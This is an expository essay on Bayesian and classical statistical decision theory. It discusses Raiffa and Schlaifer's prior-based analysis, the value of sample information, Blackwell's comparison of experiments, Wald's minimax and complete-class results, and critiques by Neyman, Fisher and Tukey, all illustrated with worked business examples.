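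In the normal case the unknown state is an average, such as the mean yield of a process, and each observation equals that average plus a bell-shaped error. If the standard deviation of the error (the usual measure of spread) is known, the mean of the sample, m, and its size, n, are a sufficient statistic, and the conjugate prior is itself a normal distribution. Let σ be the standard deviation of one observation and σ′ the standard deviation of the prior, and define n′ = σ²/σ′². The posterior mean is then

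m″ = (n′m′ + nm) / (n′ + n)

where m′ is the prior mean. This is the average that the decision maker would get by pooling the sample with n′ earlier observations whose mean was m′. A prior opinion therefore carries the weight of a definite number of observations, even if the person holding it has never made any.

Raiffa and Schlaifer warn against taking this number as a measure of how much somebody knows. It works well for normal distributions but can fail for a beta prior with a very small n′. With r′ = 0.01 and n′ = 0.02, the prior puts nearly all its probability very close to 0 and very close to 1. This is the opinion of someone convinced that the process produces either almost no defectives or almost only defectives, although a prior equivalent to a fiftieth of an observation might be expected to express almost complete ignorance. The number n′ does measure how easily new data will move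 the mean. One defective item would raise this person's mean for p from 0.5 to 0.99.

The conjugate families are also limited in shape. If a manager's best estimate of demand is 2,500 units and she would bet even money that it lies between 2,000 and 3,000, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 740 fits both statements. But a normal distribution has only one peak, so it cannot represent the opinion of a manager who expects either a great success or a complete failure, with little in between. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought the families were often rich enough to express the essentials of a person's judgement.

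### The posterior mean as an unknown quantity

When the prior and the observations are normal and the payoff of each act is linear in the state, the calculation for a choice between two acts reduces to one short formula. Linearity is a strong assumption, but many practical problems meet it. In one of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples, a factory can screen a lot of 1,000 parts for a fixed 20, plus 0.4 for each defective it replaces, or send the lot straight to assembly, where each defective costs 1. Both costs are linear in the number of defectives, and they are equal at the break-even value of about 33, so the factory should screen only if it expects more defectives than that.

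A firm is deciding whether to switch to a new production process. Keeping the old process is worth 0 and switching is worth μ, an unknown gain in thousands of dollars, so the break-even value of μ is 0. The firm's prior for μ is normal, with mean 2 and standard deviation 10. It can first run trial batches, each of which costs 0.02 (20 dollars) and gives one observation of μ with a standard deviation of 40. Since 40²/10² = 16, the prior carries as much information about μ as 16 batches.

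Because the payoff is a straight line, the expected payoff of switching equals the mean of μ, whatever the shape of the distribution. After the trial, the firm will therefore switch if its posterior mean, m″, is above 0. Before the trial, m″ is uncertain, like p″ in the launch example, and the 1961 book calls its probability distribution the "preposterous distribution". This distribution is normal here because m″ is a weighted average of a fixed number and the sample mean, which is normally distributed before the trial. Its mean is the prior mean, 2, so only its spread remains to be found.

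With no trial at all, m″ is certain to equal 2, so the spread is zero. After an endless trial m″ would equal the true μ, so beforehand its distribution is the same as the prior for μ. A larger sample thus makes the firm's eventual opinion more precise and, for the same reason, harder to predict. Raiffa and Schlaifer prove that the prior variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the variance of m″ plus the average posterior variance. Here the posterior variance is σ²/(n + n′) whatever the trial shows. Writing s for the standard deviation of m″ and replacing σ² by n′σ′² gives

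s² = σ′² − n′σ′²/(n + n′) = σ′² × n/(n + n′)

The trial changes the firm's act only if m″ falls below 0. The firm then avoids a switch with an expected payoff of m″, and gains the distance from m″ up to 0. Otherwise it gains nothing. Let u be the distance of the prior mean from the break-even value, divided by s. Averaging the gain over the normal distribution of m″ gives

EVSI = s × [φ(u) − u × Φ(−u)]

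Here φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at u, and Φ(−u) is the area under that curve to the left of −u, which equals the probability that the trial will reverse the decision. The formula also holds when the prior mean is below break-even, because the curve is symmetric. If each unit of μ were worth k instead of 1, the EVSI would be k times as large.

For the EVPI, s is the full prior standard deviation of 10 and u is 0.2, so the EVPI is 10 × (0.391 − 0.2 × 0.421) = 3.07. For a trial of 16 batches, s² is 100 × 16/32 = 50, so s is 7.07, u is 0.283, and the EVSI is 7.07 × (0.383 − 0.283 × 0.389) = 1.93. This is 63 per cent of the EVPI, from a trial that the firm should weigh equally with its prior opinion.

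### How many observations to take

| Batches | s | EVSI | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.43 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 4.47 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 7.07 | 1.93 | 0.32 | 1.61 |
| 28 | 7.98 | 2.28 | 0.56 | 1.72 |
| 40 | 8.45 | 2.47 | 0.80 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 9.28 | 2.79 | 2.00 | 0.79 |

The net gain is largest at 28 batches. At that size one more batch adds about as much to the EVSI as it costs. Calculus turns this into an equation for n:

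φ(u) × σ′n′ / [2√n × (n + n′)^(3/2)] = 0.02

The net gain hardly changes near the best size. Any trial of 20 to 40 batches comes within 0.06 of the maximum, so the firm loses little if it has slightly misjudged its prior or the cost of a batch. A fixed setup charge would not change the best size of a trial, but it could make the trial not worth running. With a charge of 1.5 the firm should still run 28 batches, for a net gain of 0.22, and with a charge of 2 it should run none.

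Raiffa and Schlaifer drew charts that give the best sample size and its net gain directly. They acknowledged that Grundy, Healy and Rees had published the result in 1956. Grundy, Healy and Rees supposed that a first sample had already been taken. They used that sample, rather than a subjective prior, to get a distribution for the unknown mean, and asked how large a second and final sample should be. Their first sample has the same role in the algebra as the n′ observations in a prior.

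For large samples, the best sample size grows roughly as the square root of the ratio of the stakes to the cost of an observation. If switching processes mattered a hundred times as much, the firm should run a trial roughly ten times as large. The usual practice of choosing a sample size to reach a fixed level of confidence does not take the stakes into account.

A more uncertain prior can call for a smaller sample. If the firm's prior standard deviation were 40 instead of 10, the EVPI would rise from 3.07 to about 15, but the best trial would shrink from 28 batches to 19. A firm with a wide prior thinks the new process is probably either much better or much worse than the old one, and a few batches are usually enough to tell which.

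When the prior clearly favours one act, a small trial may be worth almost nothing. Suppose the prior standard deviation is still 10 but the prior mean is 20. The EVPI is then only 0.085, enough to cover four batches at most, and four batches have almost no chance of reversing the decision. The firm should switch without a trial. Now suppose the prior mean is 10 and each batch costs 0.01. One batch is worth only about 0.00001, but twenty are worth 0.31 and cost 0.20. A firm that judged the trial by its first batch would wrongly reject it, because a larger sample is much more likely to change the decision.

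These cases support Raiffa and Schlaifer's insistence that the decision maker state the prior as carefully as possible when deciding whether to sample and how large a sample to take, because the answer depends heavily on it. The prior may not matter much after a large sample, when people with different priors often choose the same act.

There is no such slow start in estimation problems, where the decision maker names a number and loses in proportion to the square of the error. *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process* (Fleischhacker, Fok and colleagues, 2023) derives the EVSI for such problems when each observation is a whole number up to some limit, such as daily sales. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories, and it too is equivalent to some number of observations, α. A sample of n observations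 provides a fraction n/(n + α) of the value of knowing the true distribution.

In their example a product sells between 0 and 5 units a period, the prior has the weight of 2.5 observations, and the loss is 5 times the squared error of the forecast. Three observations are worth 2.08, or 55 per cent of the 3.81 that perfect knowledge of the distribution would be worth. The expected loss without data is 13.33, so even perfect knowledge would leave an expected loss of more than 9, because sales would still vary from one period to the next. The formula is simple because every observation improves the estimate a little, whereas in the choice between two processes an observation has value only if it might change which one is chosen. Few other problems have a formula, and for most of them analysts have to estimate the EVSI by simulation.

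### Experiments that are better for everyone

Each of these values depends on a particular decision maker's prior and payoffs. In papers of 1951 and 1953, the American mathematician David Blackwell asked when one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision maker. Raiffa already knew Blackwell's work well. He told Fienberg that he had taught Wald's theory at Columbia from a textbook by Blackwell and Meyer Girshick that was not yet in print.

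Suppose the launch firm learns its test result only through an assistant, who reports the opposite for one result in ten, chosen at random. The firm now hears "favourable" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if demand is strong, and with probability 0.34 if it is weak. The EVSI falls from 13 to 9.4. No firm, whatever its prior and payoffs, could prefer the assistant's report to the test itself, because a firm that had the test result could always add the same random errors itself. Marschak calls this garbling. The errors must not depend on the true state, because an assistant who knew something about demand and let it influence the report would be adding information.

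Blackwell proved that if experiment F is not a garbled version of experiment E, then some decision maker gets more value from F. Every way of turning the outcomes of E into reports, including random ways, gives a table with the probability of each report in each state. These tables form a convex set, meaning that any random mixture of two of them is also in the set. F's own table lies outside the set because F is not a garbled version of E, so a flat boundary separates it from the set. The coefficients in the boundary's equation can serve as payoffs for making each report in each state. A decision maker who has those payoffs and thinks the states equally likely does better with F than with E.

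A sample of 40 batches is therefore at least as good as a sample of 28 for everybody, before costs, because anyone who has 40 can discard 12. Similarly, an accurate measuring instrument is at least as good as one that adds random error to the same readings. Many other pairs of experiments have no ranking that holds for everybody. For example, a second market test might give a favourable result half the time when demand is strong and never when it is weak. Neither this test nor the first is a garbled version of the other. The table shows what each test is worth, before costs, to the launch firm and to another firm that differs only in losing 200, not 50, if it launches when demand is weak.

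| | EVSI when a failed launch loses 50 | EVSI when a failed launch loses 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 13 | 0 |
| Second test | 10 | 20 |

The firm that stands to lose 200 would not launch without evidence. It would not launch after a favourable result from the original test either, because it would still expect to lose 8. It would launch after a favourable result from the second test, because that result proves that demand is strong. The launch firm has less to lose from a failure, so it prefers the original test, which misses strong demand less often. It prefers this test even though the second is correct more often (80 per cent of the time, compared with 74).

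Blackwell's ordering leaves some pairs of experiments unranked. A single score, such as the rate of correct results or the number of bits of information, ranks these pairs, but whenever it puts one experiment in such a pair strictly ahead, some decision maker has good reason to choose the lower-scoring one.

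## The classical position: judging whole decision rules

Blackwell could compare experiments without a prior, and Jerzy Neyman wanted to compare ways of making decisions without one too. He restated his case for a meeting in New York in December 1961, the year Raiffa and Schlaifer's book appeared. Neyman (1962), in *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, begins from the observation that people who run an experiment and calculate from it want to avoid errors. If a problem supplies only the states, the acts and the sampling distributions, some errors are unavoidable. Neyman thought the decisive step was to see that the act is itself random, because it depends on the random sample outcome. The sampling distributions therefore determine how often any fixed rule for choosing an act from the outcome leads to an error in each state, and the statistician can look for a rule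 that keeps errors rare in every state.

A decision rule is a fixed way of responding to outcomes. Raiffa and Schlaifer called the backward calculation the "extensive form" and the comparison of complete plans, each made up of an experiment and a decision rule, the "normal form". The launch firm chooses its response to each test result separately in the extensive form, and chooses all its responses together in the normal form.

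Neyman accepted Bayes' theorem when the problem supplies the prior. In his example, an organism with one dominant and one recessive gene fertilises itself, and one of the offspring shows the dominant trait. Under Mendel's laws, this offspring is purebred with probability 1/3 and a hybrid with probability 2/3. It then fertilises itself and becomes a parent. Each of its offspring is certain to show the dominant trait if the parent is purebred, and has a 3/4 chance of showing it if the parent is a hybrid. If the parent has ten offspring and all show the trait, the probability that the parent is purebred rises from 1/3 to 0.90.

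Neyman thought such problems were rare. The number of defective pairs in a lot of shoes made in San Francisco probably has nothing to do with the number in a lot made in New York, and he thought treating both as draws from one distribution went somewhat against common sense. The manager Raiffa and Schlaifer had in mind has evidence from hundreds of earlier lots from one supplier, which a buyer of unrelated lots lacks.

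### Four rules for the launch firm

The market test has two results and the firm has two acts, so there are four decision rules. The table shows how often each one leads to a launch and what it earns on average, before the cost of the test.

| Rule | Chance of launching if demand strong | Chance of launching if demand weak | Payoff if strong | Payoff if weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always launch | 1 | 1 | 100 | −50 |
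| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch if favourable | 0.8 | 0.3 | 80 | −15 |
| Launch if unfavourable | 0.2 | 0.7 | 20 | −35 |

Each payoff is the chance of a launch multiplied by what a launch earns in that state. The first two rules do not depend on the result, so the firm can follow them without buying the test.

Neyman and Pearson worked with error probabilities. A firm that follows the test launches into weak demand with probability 0.3 and stays out of strong demand with probability 0.2. Their method sets an upper limit on the probability of one error and then makes the other as rare as possible. This can lead to poor outcomes if the limit is set without considering the consequences. Suppose the firm limits the probability of launching into weak demand to 0.05. The best rule under that limit is to launch after one favourable result in six, chosen at random, so the firm launches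 into strong demand with probability only 0.13. After paying 5 for the test, it earns 8.3 on average if demand is strong and loses 7.5 if it is weak. It would do better in both states by running the test one time in six, following the result, and otherwise staying out. It would then earn 12.5 on average if demand is strong and lose 3.3 if it is weak.

Wald replaced error probabilities with average losses. The risk function of a rule d gives its average loss in each state:

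R(θ, d) = sum over z of P(z | θ) × L(d(z), θ)

Here L(a, θ) is the loss from act a when the state is θ. The two payoff columns in the table are risk functions with the sign reversed. Calculating them requires payoffs and a sampling distribution but no prior.

The main attraction of the classical approach is that its figures are correct whatever anybody believes about demand. After costs, following the test earns 75 on average if demand is strong and loses 20 if it is weak. The value of 18 that the firm calculated for the same plan depends on its prior of 0.4 for strong demand. If only one such product in ten meets strong demand, the plan loses 10.5 on average, and the firm could not detect this from the backward calculation. A regulator who has to publish a policy before the data arrive, and who answers to people with different opinions, has good reason to prefer figures that do not depend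 on an opinion.

### Choosing without a prior

One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Launching only after an unfavourable result is inadmissible, because launching only after a favourable one earns more in both states.

Domination can rule out plans that look sensible. *Elementary Decision Theory* (Chernoff and Moses, 1959) describes an electrical contractor who has to wire a house for 15, 20 or 30 amps without knowing how much current the family will use. He can ask the future occupant, who gives one of four answers. A rule assigns one of the three wires to each answer, so there are 81 rules. One is to install 15-amp wire after the lowest answer, 20-amp after the next and 30-amp after the other two. Its average loss is 1.5, 2.5 or 3 units, depending on the type of family. It therefore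 dominates the seemingly safe rule of installing 30-amp wire in every house, which has a loss of 3 units whatever the family uses.

Raiffa and Schlaifer rejected the component test in their book using a prior of 0.7 that the component is sound. From their own table of rules, an engineer who runs the test and follows its result has an average utility of 85 if the component is sound and 53 if it needs adjusting. An engineer who skips the test, leaves the component alone with probability 0.2, and otherwise adjusts it has averages of 86 and 73. The second plan is better in both cases, so the test plan is inadmissible and no prior could make it the best choice.

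Usually several admissible rules remain. For the launch firm, they include launching at once, staying out, and running the test and following it. In some problems, admissibility doesn't eliminate any rules. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers policymakers whose data would leave a treatment's benefit uncertain however large the sample. If the data did determine the benefit, a 1956 result of Karlin and Rubin would leave only threshold rules, which adopt the treatment when the estimate exceeds some cut-off. Because the data don't, every rule is admissible, and the policymaker needs another criterion.

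Wald's criterion was minimax, which means choosing the plan whose largest loss across the states is smallest. The choice depends on what counts as a loss. If loss is the negative of the payoff, the criterion becomes maximin payoff, and the firm chooses the plan with the best worst case. If it is opportunity loss, the criterion is minimax regret. The figures below include the cost of the test.

| Plan | Payoff if strong | Payoff if weak | Regret if strong | Regret if weak |
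|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 100 | −50 | 0 | 50 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Test, launch if favourable | 75 | −20 | 25 | 20 |
| Test, launch if unfavourable | 15 | −40 | 85 | 40 |

Under maximin payoff the firm stays out, because every other plan loses money if demand is weak. It would refuse even a test that cost 1 and erred once in a million, because it would still lose a little in the weak state. Savage considered this form of the criterion untenable for the same reason. His example is a person who owns a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away loses 1, while using it loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. The maximin criterion requires the person to throw the ladder away, no matter how many inspections suggest that it is sound.

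Minimax regret is more reasonable. Among the four plans, running the test and following it has the smallest maximum regret, 25. The firm can reduce this by choosing at random between two plans. If it tests with probability q and otherwise launches at once, its expected regret is 25q if demand is strong and 20q + 50(1 − q) if it is weak. The larger of these is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 10/11, where both are about 22.7. A firm with a prior never needs to randomize, because the expected payoff of a mixture is an average of the expected payoffs of its parts and cannot exceed the best of them.

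Savage, who had once held the objectivist view, offered the best defence of minimax regret he could. Suppose an adviser recommends a different plan because of long experience or a broker's tip. The decision maker can answer that the advice may be wrong, whereas nobody disputes the limit on the regret from the minimax-regret plan. This answer is persuasive when the limit is small compared with what other plans might cost, and cheap evidence often makes it small. Even a believer in personal probability might accept it if his probabilities felt too vague to act on.

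Minimising the maximum regret is much less persuasive as a general rule. Savage imagined an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. A person following the rule has to toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet, although anyone writing in 1954 knew which side was more likely to win.

The launch firm also illustrates another difficulty, which Chernoff found. Suppose a rival offers the firm a contract that would rule out a launch, earn 24 if demand is weak and lose 500 if it is strong. The best payoff in the weak state is now 24 instead of 0, so the three plans each have 24 more regret there. To minimise its maximum regret, the firm should now test with probability 0.8 and stay out without testing with probability 0.2. It never accepts the contract, yet because of the offer it switches from sometimes launching without testing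 to sometimes staying out without testing, although it has learned nothing about demand. Savage compared such behaviour to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, one will take a duck instead of a chicken. He concluded that minimax regret is at best a rule of thumb.

### Why the two forms agree once there is a prior

If the firm does have a prior, the normal and extensive forms always lead to the same plan. Fix an experiment e. In the normal form, the value of a rule d is its average utility in each state, weighted by the prior:

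sum over θ of P(θ) × [sum over z of P(z | θ) × u(e, z, d(z), θ)]

Nothing changes if the sum over outcomes is taken last. By Bayes' theorem, P(θ) × P(z | θ) is the same number as P(z) × P(θ | z), so the value of the rule is also

sum over z of P(z) × [sum over θ of P(θ | z) × u(e, z, d(z), θ)]

The bracket is the expected utility of the act d(z) after outcome z. Each outcome now has a term of its own, and the choice of act for one outcome does not affect the terms for the others. To make the total as large as possible, the decision maker should therefore choose, for each outcome, the act with the highest posterior expected utility. That is the backward calculation. Since the two methods give every experiment the same value, they also lead to the same choice of experiment. (When there are infinitely many states or outcomes, the sums must converge well enough for a change of order to be harmless,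 which bounded utilities guarantee.)

For the launch firm, weighting each plan's payoffs after costs by 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same values as the tree, 10, 0 and 18, and gives −18 for the plan that acts against the test result.

A sample of 50 items can contain anything from 0 to 50 defectives, so an inspector who must accept or reject has 2⁵¹ possible rules, more than two quadrillion. The extensive form requires only 51 separate comparisons.

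The argument depends on the prior, because without one there is no P(z) and the outcomes cannot be given separate terms. A minimax-regret rule cannot be found one outcome at a time, because the largest regret across the states depends on the whole rule. The best response to a favourable result can therefore depend on the planned response to an unfavourable one. This is also why classical statisticians take account of outcomes that never occurred.

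### Wald's complete-class theorem

A Bayes rule is a rule with the highest expected utility, or the smallest average risk, for some prior. Wald did not believe that every problem has a prior, but in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) he proved that, under weak conditions, for any rule outside the class of Bayes rules there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no greater in any state. A statistician who considers only Bayes rules therefore gives up nothing, even if he cares only about risk functions.

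With two states, a diagram is enough to prove the central point. Plot each of the firm's plans as a point, with its payoff in strong demand on the horizontal axis and its payoff in weak demand on the vertical axis. Random mixtures fill in the space between the points and make a polygon. The admissible plans lie along its upper right edge, which runs from staying out at (0, 0), through the test plan at (75, −20), to launching at once at (100, −50). At any point on this edge, a straight line can touch the polygon without cutting into it. The line has the equation

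p × (payoff if strong) + (1 − p) × (payoff if weak) = constant

for some p between 0 and 1. Every other plan lies on the line or below it, so the plan at the point of contact is the best one for somebody whose prior probability of strong demand is p. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) uses the same geometry for problems with many states.

The slopes of the edge show which priors favor each plan. Staying out is best when p is below 4/19, about 0.21. The test plan is best from there up to 6/11, about 0.55, and launching at once is best above that. Board members whose priors lie between 0.25 and 0.5 can therefore agree to run the test without agreeing on a probability. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought the normal form might be especially attractive for groups like this, whose members agree about everything except the prior.

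The minimax-regret plan is also a Bayes rule. It mixes testing with launching immediately, which is optimal only at p = 6/11, where the two are equally good. After the rival offers its contract, the minimax mixture corresponds to p = 4/19. So a firm that minimises its maximum regret behaves as if the offer had changed its opinion of demand, lowering p from 0.55 to 0.21.

Savage discusses an estimation problem, due to Herman Rubin, with the same feature. A statistician finds x defectives in a sample of n items and estimates the proportion p in the whole process, with a loss equal to the square of the error. The usual estimate is x/n. The minimax estimate is

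(x + √n/2) / (n + √n)

The minimax estimate is the posterior mean for a beta prior with n′ = √n and r′ = √n/2. With a sample of 100,000, the statistician is in effect adding 316 imaginary items, half of them defective. With a sample of a million, there would be 1,000 imaginary items, so the implied prior depends on the sample size and not on any knowledge of the process. At a sample size of 100,000, the minimax estimate has an expected loss 0.6 per cent smaller than that of x/n if p is exactly one half. Its expected loss is larger than that of x/n when p is 0.04 away from one half, and nearly three times as large at p = 0.9.

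The exact theorem depends on how many states there are. Duanmu and Roy (2016) review its history in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. If there are finitely many states and losses are finite, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, and every Bayes rule whose prior gives some probability to each state is admissible. With infinitely many states, an admissible rule need not be a Bayes rule. For example, the sample mean is an admissible estimate of a single normal mean under squared error, but it is not the Bayes rule for any prior. A normal prior has the same effect as n′ earlier observations, so the posterior mean equals the sample mean for every sample only if n′ is zero, which would require an infinitely spread-out prior. The sample mean is a limit of Bayes rules as n′ shrinks towards zero.

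Under suitable conditions, every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules, but a limit of Bayes rules need not be admissible. The sample means are such a limit, yet Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that another rule dominates them when a statistician estimates three or more unrelated normal means together and adds up the squared errors.

The theorem needs conditions because a best rule may not exist. Duanmu and Roy give the example of a person who must name a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1, and loses that amount. Naming half as much is always better, so no choice is admissible. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) excludes such cases by requiring, among other things, that the set of attainable risks include its boundary. Duanmu and Roy remove most of the conditions by allowing priors with infinitely small probabilities. They prove that a rule is within an infinitesimal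 of optimal for some such prior exactly when no other rule beats it by a fixed margin in every state.

### Raiffa and Schlaifer's claim to complete the theory

Raiffa and Schlaifer thought anyone who chooses among admissible plans is already weighing the states against each other. They therefore described the prior as a "mere weighting device" for doing this openly. They described their theory as a formal completion of the classical one. On this view, a theory like Wald's, which includes numerical losses but no weights, is a partial completion.

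They also argued that consistent choice requires such weights. For this argument, they treated each plan as a list of average utilities, one for each state, and made three assumptions about a person's preferences among these lists.

1. A plan that dominates another is preferable to it.
2. A small enough loss in one state can always be made up by a small gain in another, so that the person is indifferent to the exchange.
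3. Mixing the same third plan, in the same proportion, into two equally good plans leaves them equally good. This is "pigs is pigs" again.

Suppose the launch firm is indifferent between staying out, (0, 0), and some plan with payoffs (60, −40). Mixing each half and half with staying out gives (0, 0) and (30, −20), and by the third assumption the firm is indifferent between these as well. Other mixtures give the rest of the line from (0, 0) to (60, −40), so the firm's indifference curves must be straight.

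The indifference lines must also be parallel. Because the firm is indifferent between staying out and the plan (60, −40), it is also indifferent between mixing any other plan with staying out and mixing it, in the same proportions, with (60, −40). The two mixtures differ by a multiple of (60, −40), so every indifference line has the same slope. The firm therefore ranks plans by a weighted average of the two payoffs, with a weight w on strong demand that satisfies 60w = 40(1 − w), so w = 0.4. The first assumption ensures that both weights are positive. Since they add up to 1, they obey the rules of probability, and the firm may as well use them from the start of the analysis.

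Savage similarly wrote in the 1971 preface to his book that careful study of admissibility "leads almost inexorably to the recognition of personal probabilities". He described the personal approach as a late development of Neyman and Pearson's ideas.

### Whose weights?

A classical statistician can accept Wald's theorem and still reject this conclusion. The theorem matches each admissible rule to some prior after the fact, but it gives no reason to start from one prior rather than another. Three directors might put the probability of strong demand at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The first would stay out, the second would run the test and the third would launch at once. All three plans are admissible, and all three directors satisfy Raiffa and Schlaifer's assumptions, so consistency is not enough to determine which plan the firm should follow.

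Neyman objected in this way to every method that fills in a missing prior. Some authors recommend a uniform distribution for someone who knows nothing, and others defend a different function with what he called "an impressive array of axioms". Neither prior comes from the problem, and Neyman called permission or instruction to use such a prior "dogmatic" and said that it "solves no problem". When two such methods disagreed, he wanted to know which would lead to fewer errors.

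His objection is stronger against priors presented as neutral or universal than against Raiffa and Schlaifer's, which belong to a particular decision maker who bears the consequences. They never claimed that one director had to accept another's weights. But an openly personal prior gives an outsider no assurance about the rule, and Neyman wanted statistics to provide that assurance.

The two sides also disagree about whether a person must be able to rank all possible acts. Savage traced this disagreement to his postulate that preferences put all acts in a single order. Objectivists have to reject it, he argued, because together with the sure-thing principle it implies personal probabilities. A classical statistician can say that two admissible rules are simply not comparable. Raiffa and Schlaifer replied that the decision maker has to act, and so has to choose. This doesn't establish that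 a complete ranking is necessary, because a person can choose once from one list of plans without ranking all possible plans. But without such a ranking, a person can behave like the firm in Chernoff's example, which changes what it does because of an offer it would never accept.

Neyman preferred to get the weights from data, and he praised two ideas of the American statistician Herbert Robbins. The first applies to a clinic that sees many patients from the same population. The doctor can use past test results, which contain information about how common each condition is, in place of a prior. The second, which Robbins published in 1950, applies even when the cases are unrelated. Suppose there are many questions, each with a true state of −1 or +1, and one observation for each with a normal error of standard deviation 1. Testing each question on its own gives a wrong answer about 16 per cent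 of the time. Robbins used the average of all the observations to move the cut-off for every question. If one state in ten is +1, the error rate falls to about 7 per cent, but if half are, it stays at about 16 per cent.

Neyman admitted that some people would find this "revolting", since the decision about one manufacturer's shoes would depend on defects in its competitors' shoes. The method works because the average of the observations is a rough estimate of the proportion of states that are +1, so the cut-off is close to the one that a Bayesian who knew this proportion would use. The method needs many similar decisions, so a firm with a single product and no comparable history cannot use it. If the firm uses minimax regret instead, it acts as if a probability were 6/11, although none of its directors believes that.

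## Critics who find the form too narrow

Neyman disagreed with Raiffa and Schlaifer about where the weights on the states should come from, but he shared their assumption that a statistical analysis ends in the choice of an act. Ronald Fisher thought this assumption misrepresented science. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), he complained that people had reinterpreted the ordinary significance test as a kind of acceptance procedure leading to "decisions" in Wald's sense. An acceptance procedure is a fixed rule for a long series of similar cases, such as lots arriving at a factory. Box (1982) reports that Fisher thought Neyman–Pearson theory was a good model for inspecting lots, but not in itself a suitable basis for scientific research.

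Fisher's main objection was that nobody can measure the loss from a mistaken scientific conclusion. A manufacturer who accepts a bad lot can estimate the loss, but a physicist who publishes a slightly wrong value for a constant does not know who will use it or for what. Fisher saw research as an attempt to improve public knowledge for people with many different aims, and he did not believe that any unit could measure the consequences of learning something this year instead of later. He also regarded scientific conclusions as provisional. A scientist can return to the data, notice something odd and change the question, whereas an inspector who follows a rule does not think about the particular lot.

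Fisher also accused Wald of knowing nothing about experimental design and of assuming that it was part of acceptance procedures. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, replied by listing the pages of Wald's book that mention experiments or experimenters, 58 out of 167. The list shows that Wald didn't ignore experiments, but it doesn't answer Fisher's main objection, because Wald's experimenter always ends by choosing an act whose losses are given in the problem.

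### Conclusions and decisions

The American statistician John Tukey made a related argument in a 1955 dinner talk, published in 1960 as "Conclusions vs Decisions" and summarized in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (Lakens, 2022). For Tukey, to make a decision is to "act for the present as if" something were true. People can do this on very little evidence, and they can even act on two incompatible assumptions at once, as when someone buys a train ticket for a holiday in three months and also takes out life insurance in case they die tomorrow. A conclusion is a statement that scientists accept "unless and until unusually strong evidence to the contrary arises". They reach it without considering the consequences and add it to a body of knowledge on which others can build.

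In the launch firm's problem, the probability of strong demand after a favourable market test is 0.64, and the firm should launch. But nobody would record "demand for this product is strong" as an established fact on that evidence.

Tukey defended conclusions mainly because of how science is organised. In the early days of the Royal Society, most of the people who mattered could meet in one room and agree on what to do next. Scientists can't do that now, so they need short statements that others can rely on without reassessing all the evidence. Tukey listed four kinds of difficulty, from communication to mathematics, and thought any one of them would prevent decision theory from replacing conclusions for a long time.

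The distinction between conclusions and decisions is hard to apply. Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, found the two categories clear enough as descriptions, but not distinct enough to tell a researcher which method to use. Lakens finds the distinction useful but admits that researchers often have to build on findings that are not firmly established, because they cannot repeat every earlier study. Tukey required low error rates for conclusions, and someone has to choose those rates. A field that tolerates false findings in 5 per cent of tests where there is nothing to find, rather than 1 per cent, has weighed false findings against missed ones, even if it did so only once, for all its researchers.

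The British statistician David Cox took a more moderate position in a 1958 paper, *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*. He described a statistical inference as a statement about a population, made from observations, with a measure of its uncertainty. A decision also requires losses, prior information and a list of possible acts. Even when the aim is a decision, Cox thought it helpful to establish what the data show before bringing in these more disputable elements. Raiffa and Schlaifer's calculation allows this separation, since a favourable market test multiplies the odds on strong demand by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, whatever the firm's prior and payoffs.

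### Raiffa and Schlaifer on scientific reports

Raiffa and Schlaifer replied to this kind of objection in a short passage on reporting scientific experiments, by which they presumed people meant experiments "carried out with no immediate action problem in mind". They asked why readers want to know how reliable a result is. A physicist reading the value of a constant may be wondering whether to measure it more accurately before using it, and an engineer may need to know how large a safety margin to leave. Both have a decision to make, even if the experimenter has none. Raiffa and Schlaifer used "decision" broadly enough to cover the choice between treating a theory as sufficiently confirmed and doing more research on it.

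Since readers have different priors and problems, the experimenter cannot supply the probabilities each of them needs, but can supply the sufficient statistics, from which every reader can calculate a posterior. Raiffa and Schlaifer called it "completely intolerable" to report results in a way that prevents readers from recovering these statistics.

A statement of significance alone does not let readers combine a result with their own prior. Suppose a firm considering a new production process has a prior mean of 2 for the gain, with the weight of 16 trial batches. It reads that another company ran 16 batches and found no significant difference at the 5 per cent level. If the other company's average was 4, the firm's posterior mean is 3 and it should switch. But the average could also have been −15, which is not significant with so few batches, and then the posterior mean is −6.5 and the firm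 should keep the old process. The published statement fits both cases, even though it includes the sample size.

Raiffa and Schlaifer also allowed experimenters to report the posterior probability that a quantity exceeds some standard value, calculated from a flat prior, when many readers will want to know this and will have wide priors. The report should warn that the probability is wrong for anyone whose prior is not roughly flat. Experimenters who have good information from outside the experiment should also give their own posterior, and state and defend the prior behind it.

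For an individual reader, this is a good answer to Fisher. It accepts that the experimenter need not choose an act or estimate a loss, and it explains why the report is still useful to people who must. It is a weaker answer to Tukey, who doubted that a large scientific community could work if every reader had to do the calculation. It also depends on the statistical model. When a report gives 10 defectives in 100 items, the two numbers are sufficient if the items are independent, but they would not show whether all ten defectives came in a row. Raiffa and Schlaifer limited their advice to cases with no substantial doubt about the process that generated the data. Box thought that criticising a model was essential to scientific work and required reasoning about repeated samples, which Bayesian calculation could not replace.

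### Rating experiments by information

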